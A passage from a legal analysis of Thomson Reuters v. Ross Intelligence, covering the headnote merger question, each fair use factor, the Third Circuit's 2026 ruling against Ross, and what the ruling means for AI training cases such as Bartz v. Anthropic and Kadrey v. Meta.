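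The best reply is that Bibas chose the 2,243 headnotes because each was worded differently enough from the opinion to show which one the drafter had copied. So each point of law had at least one other accurate wording, the judge's own, which Ross already had in its collection of opinions.

This answers Ross's claim that it would be nearly impossible to state a holding without using Westlaw's words. The answer is weaker where the judge's version is too long or too dependent on context to use as a question. Some of the 2,243 headnotes may be as short and constrained as the Nevada one, and merger might have protected Ross's use of those. But Ross asked the court to rule that no headnote could have copyright, which gave the judges little reason to separate headnotes with strong claims to protection from those with weak ones.

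## The fair use defense

Ross had to prove that its copying was fair, and most of the argument was about two factors, the purpose of the copying and its effect on Thomson Reuters's market. Bibas left the whole defense to a jury in 2023. In 2025 he found that both factors favored Thomson Reuters and rejected the defense.

### The video game cases

Ross's users never saw a headnote, so Ross compared its copying to the copying in two Ninth Circuit video game cases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied the code on Sega's cartridges and converted it into readable form to learn what the Genesis console required, then wrote its own Genesis games to sell. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that played PlayStation games on a computer. The Ninth Circuit sided with both companies on fair use. *Connectix* was especially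 useful to Ross because the new program competed with Sony's console, and the court treated any resulting loss of sales as legitimate competition.

In 2023 Bibas thought these cases might protect Ross, depending on how it had trained its model. The copying was transformative if Ross had used the headnotes only to train the model on language patterns so that it could find good quotations from opinions, but not if Ross had used them to reproduce the creative work of Westlaw's editors. The two sides described the training differently, so he left the question to a jury.

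Ross would have had a decent chance with that jury because LambdaMART ranks passages and cannot write headnotes or any other text. Thomson Reuters could have answered that the memos also taught the model which passages went with which points of law, and that Westlaw's editors had made many of those pairings.

### Why *Warhol* changed the result

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* concerned Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, on which Warhol had based a series of portraits. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the portraits to a magazine publisher. The Supreme Court held in May 2023 that this license had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, which was to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and that Warhol's changes to the image did not outweigh that. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit summarized the rule as meaning that a commercial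 use with the same or a very similar purpose will often fail the purpose factor, unless the user has another justification for copying.

Bibas first ruled four months after *Warhol* but declined to "overread" that decision, according to the case summary on Knowing Machines. In 2025 he centered his analysis on it. Ross was a commercial company, and its tool answered legal questions with relevant opinions, much as Westlaw does, so Bibas found that the use had no further purpose or different character.

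He gave two reasons why the video game cases did not help Ross. The cases involved computer code, which mostly serves a function, and the companies had to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas in it. Ross did not need the headnotes to reach the law, because it already had the opinions.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who writes about copyright and machine learning, questioned this reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). He pointed to Google's win over Oracle in a case about Java code in Google's Android phone software. Google copied the code so that programmers could keep using commands they already knew. Other smartphones worked without it, so the copying was useful but hardly essential.

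Sag also complained that Bibas had ignored comparable cases about plagiarism detection and the digitization of libraries for text analysis. In those cases, courts allowed companies and universities to copy entire works because computers would analyze the copies and no one would read them in place of the originals. The omission is a real flaw in the ruling, but those cases might not have helped Ross, because its tool competed with Westlaw in a way that a plagiarism checker does not compete with student essays.

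### Purpose or technique

Cendali's main argument about the purpose of Ross's use was that the technique did not matter. According to the Third Circuit's transcript, she called training "just a means to an end" and said that both companies' end was a legal research platform. Davies wanted the judges to look at what Ross had done with the headnotes. Westlaw's readers use them to understand and find opinions, while Ross turned them into data for teaching a model the language of the law. *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2025), which supported Ross, called that purpose "highly transformative".

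Bove asked Davies several times how using Ross would have differed from logging into Westlaw. Davies eventually said that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same." He added that this did not make the use unfair, and that Ross's product worked very differently internally. But if the purpose of the finished product is what matters, he had largely conceded that the two products served the same one.

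*Warhol* does not fully settle whether courts should consider the purpose of the copying or of the final product. The foundation's copying and its product were almost the same thing, a picture in a magazine, so the Court did not have to choose. In *Sega*, by contrast, the immediate purpose was to study code and the final purpose was to sell games. Cendali's approach, which focuses on the final product, prevents a competitor from excusing its copying just by adding a technical step. Its weakness is that a judge can describe a product's purpose so broadly that it fits many products, such as to "provide information". Ross's product was close enough to Westlaw that this hardly mattered.

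Davies also had trouble with the question of whether the copying was necessary. Bove observed that people cannot read the code in *Sega*, whereas Ross's employees could read judicial opinions. Davies replied that fair use has no strict necessity requirement and that Ross, as a startup, had been under great time pressure. Bove said that this "sounds very commercial."

### Did Ross take customers from Westlaw?

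In 2023 Bibas thought a jury might find that Ross's platform was new enough to serve a different market from Westlaw's. By 2025 he had concluded that Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and that Ross had not shown that its copying would not harm the market.

There was strong evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's advertisements compared the two products directly, that its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's, and that its executives hoped it would be a substitute for Westlaw. Some law firms switched. At the hearing, Cendali cited an advertisement with the message "Choose Ross or Westlaw".

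Davies freely admitted that Ross was a competitor, but he argued that copyright protects the headnotes, not Westlaw's whole business, and that no one buys headnotes separately. The advertisements did not mention headnotes, Ross's users never received any, and some customers had left Ross to go back to Westlaw. Bove seemed to find this somewhat persuasive and told Cendali that the competition seemed "a little disconnected" from the use of the headnotes.

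Ross's best argument on fair use was probably that it did not give customers copies of the headnotes, even if firms stopped paying for them when they left Westlaw for Ross's better search engine. Cendali answered that the relevant market is Westlaw subscriptions, because that is how customers get headnotes. The ranking model also partly served the purpose of a headnote, which is to lead a lawyer to the right passage.

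Montgomery-Reeves cited the Third Circuit's own 2003 decision in *Video Pipeline*. Disney used its film trailers to attract people to its website, where it sold other things. Although Disney did not sell the trailers separately, the court found that another company's unauthorized previews of its films could harm its website business. Davies said the case was different because Video Pipeline had shown the copied material to the public.

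The burden of proof also hurt Ross. Davies argued that Thomson Reuters should produce real numbers, since only Westlaw had its subscriber records, and asked how Ross could prove the absence of harm. But he conceded that the burden was Ross's. Cendali added that under the market factor, courts consider not just one defendant's sales but what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. If any competitor could train on headnotes for free, she argued, Westlaw would have less reason to keep paying editors to write them.

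### The disputed market for training data

In 2025, Bibas also found harm to a potential market for headnotes as AI training data. He considered it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever used them that way, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025).

Davies called this circular. Any copier could have paid for a license, so an owner can always claim to have lost a fee. If that loss counts as market harm, the market factor favors the owner before anyone has asked whether the use was fair. A company that discovers a new use for a work also creates the market it is then accused of harming. Davies said Ross was the only company that had used headnotes for this kind of AI.

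Cendali answered with evidence that the market was more than hypothetical:

- Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI on headnotes four years before Ross existed.
- Other legal research companies would find such data useful.
- Ross itself had paid LegalEase for the material.

Davies replied that Thomson Reuters's early system dated from 2011 and only led from one headnote to another, without finding opinions.

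Cendali had won with a similar argument in the TVEyes case. The Second Circuit reasoned that customers' willingness to pay TVEyes for searchable clips showed that Fox could have earned money by licensing them. Ross's million-dollar payment is similar evidence of demand, though part of it paid for the contractors' labor.

Demand does not fully answer the circularity objection, because people may be willing to pay for a use that the law allows for free. The usual solution is to count lost license fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and to exclude fees for transformative uses. The licensing argument therefore depends on the purpose of Ross's use. If that use was not transformative, Thomson Reuters can count the lost fees as harm without first assuming that Ross needed a license.

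Another difficulty is that Thomson Reuters probably lost no fee from Ross, because it had refused Ross a license. It lost the exclusive use of its headnotes to improve its own products, a harm Cendali listed separately. That loss is more plausible than a market in which Westlaw sells training data to its rivals.

### The nature of the headnotes and the amount copied

In 2025 Bibas found that the nature of the work and the amount taken favored Ross, as the law firm Sterne Kessler notes. Headnotes involve some creativity, but much less than a novel or a painting. For the amount taken, he considered what Ross had made available to the public, and its users received no headnotes.

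Cendali thought he was wrong about how to judge the amount copied. He had borrowed the test from the Google Books case, in which the question was whether people would read short excerpts in a search tool instead of buying the books. She argued that whether users see the copied text matters less when the copying helps build a rival search tool. She also said Ross had taken the "heart" of Westlaw, the editorial content that distinguishes it from a plain collection of judicial opinions.

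Both sides defined the copyrighted work differently to suit each fair use factor. When discussing the market, Davies said the work was a single headnote, but he measured the amount taken against all 28 million headnotes. Thomson Reuters pointed to the whole Westlaw platform when discussing the market, but its argument about the amount taken was strongest if each headnote was a separate work.

Restrepo asked Davies who should win if the nature of the work and the amount used favored Ross, but purpose and market effect favored Thomson Reuters. "We win, Your Honor," Davies said. Cendali said she knew of no case in which a defendant had won on that split. The nature of the work rarely decides a case, and how much a defendant may copy depends largely on its purpose.

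### The Third Circuit's decision

The panel agreed with Bibas on three fair use factors but reversed him on the amount taken (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Slightly favors Ross |
| Amount taken | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

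The judges accepted that using the headnotes only in training was "arguably" a slight difference in purpose. But they found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law. They distinguished the Google Books case because that search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw.

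The court distinguished the software cases on necessity. Ross could have written its questions from the opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was faster. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. This doesn't fully answer Sag's point about Google and Java, but Google at least wanted to let programmers use their existing skills on a new platform, while Ross had no compatibility problem to solve.

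The court ruled against Ross on the amount taken for the same reason. It found that Ross had copied more than it needed, since the opinions were available and its purpose was not transformative. Each headnote was also a complete work, so taking only 0.08% of the collection did not help Ross. The market factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, which was enough to decide the factor even without a market for training data.

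Brinsa also describes a footnote about Ross's conduct. After learning that it would break Westlaw's terms, Ross tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account while hiding his employer. When Bove raised the subject at the hearing, Davies answered that fair use does not depend on good behavior and that any license violations belonged in the rest of the lawsuit. The court said good faith, to whatever extent it still matters, counted against Ross.

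### *ASTM v. UpCodes*

Ross's most promising recent precedent came from the Third Circuit itself. ASTM, which writes technical standards, sued UpCodes, which posts building codes online for free. Governments had made some of ASTM's standards law by referring to them in those codes, and UpCodes posted the standards word for word. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the Third Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to order UpCodes to stop, because the company was likely to succeed with its fair use defense.

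LawNext (2026) reported that each side claimed the UpCodes decision as support. In its brief, ROSS Intelligence (2026) argued that fair use "encourages an innovator to copy available legal standards when building a new research platform". The comparison has some appeal because UpCodes, also a for-profit company dealing in legal material, published entire standards, while Ross published no headnotes. It seems odd that Ross's less visible copying was not fair use if UpCodes's copying probably was.

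But a standard that a government has adopted sets out what the law requires, and no one can report its exact requirements without using its words. A headnote never becomes law, and anyone can read the opinion without it. The market evidence also differed. The law firm Reed Smith noted that UpCodes posts only versions that governments have adopted, which are usually not the latest editions. ASTM could therefore still sell its newer standards, whereas Ross was trying to replace Westlaw's current product.

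The *UpCodes* ruling also came at an early stage. The appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had reasonably thought UpCodes likely to win, so a full record could still have led to a different result. Cendali took the ruling to mean that the defendant must show a lack of market harm. Davies opened his argument by saying that *UpCodes* required a ruling for Ross, but the panel evidently disagreed.

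### What the ruling means for generative AI

Both courts limited their rulings. Bibas wrote in 2025 that "only non-generative AI is before me today." The Third Circuit also emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately.

Sag had called Bibas's distinction "murky", with some reason. Davies told the panel that Ross could have made its tool generate answers but chose to return quotations. It is not obvious why that choice should have made the training less fair. The better distinction is between products that compete with the copied work and those that do something else. A chatbot trained on headnotes to answer legal questions would be generative, but the Third Circuit's reasoning would probably still apply to it.

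Two California rulings from June 2025 show how the analysis can differ for a general-purpose model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative and a fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI developer, mainly because the authors had little evidence of market harm. But he thought that in many other cases, AI-generated works could flood the market and reduce sales of the books used in training.

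Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for AI training licenses as market harm. This fits the usual solution to the circularity problem, which is to exclude lost licensing fees when the use is transformative, as both considered the training to be. Alsup also distinguished Ross's tool from Claude. Cendali quoted him to the Third Circuit as saying that training a competing tool to find court opinions "was not transformative".

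Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, read the decision broadly for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Parts of the reasoning do favor owners. In any AI case, courts could look past the training process to the finished product, and an owner could argue that a developer copied unlicensed works merely because copying was easier than paying for them. Authors Alliance, on the other side, called the decision a "disservice to fair use".

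Brinsa read the decision more narrowly, as providing a method but not a ruling on ChatGPT. This seems closer to the truth. Judges in other circuits do not have to follow the Third Circuit, and few AI developers have advertised their product as a replacement for the work they copied. A model trained on millions of books can write code or translate a letter, which no single book was meant to do. The argument for infringement is stronger when the output competes with the training material, as an AI-written romance novel might compete with human ones. Even then, a judge would have to decide whether competition from new books counts as substitution for the old ones.

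Thomson Reuters did not need or ask for a rule against all AI training. Hughes reported in *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* that the brief by Means and colleagues contrasted Ross, a direct competitor of Westlaw, with the developers in other AI cases. That contrast leaves room for some training to be fair use. Cendali similarly told the judges at the hearing that a defendant cannot "just say AI" and expect the same answer on every set of facts.
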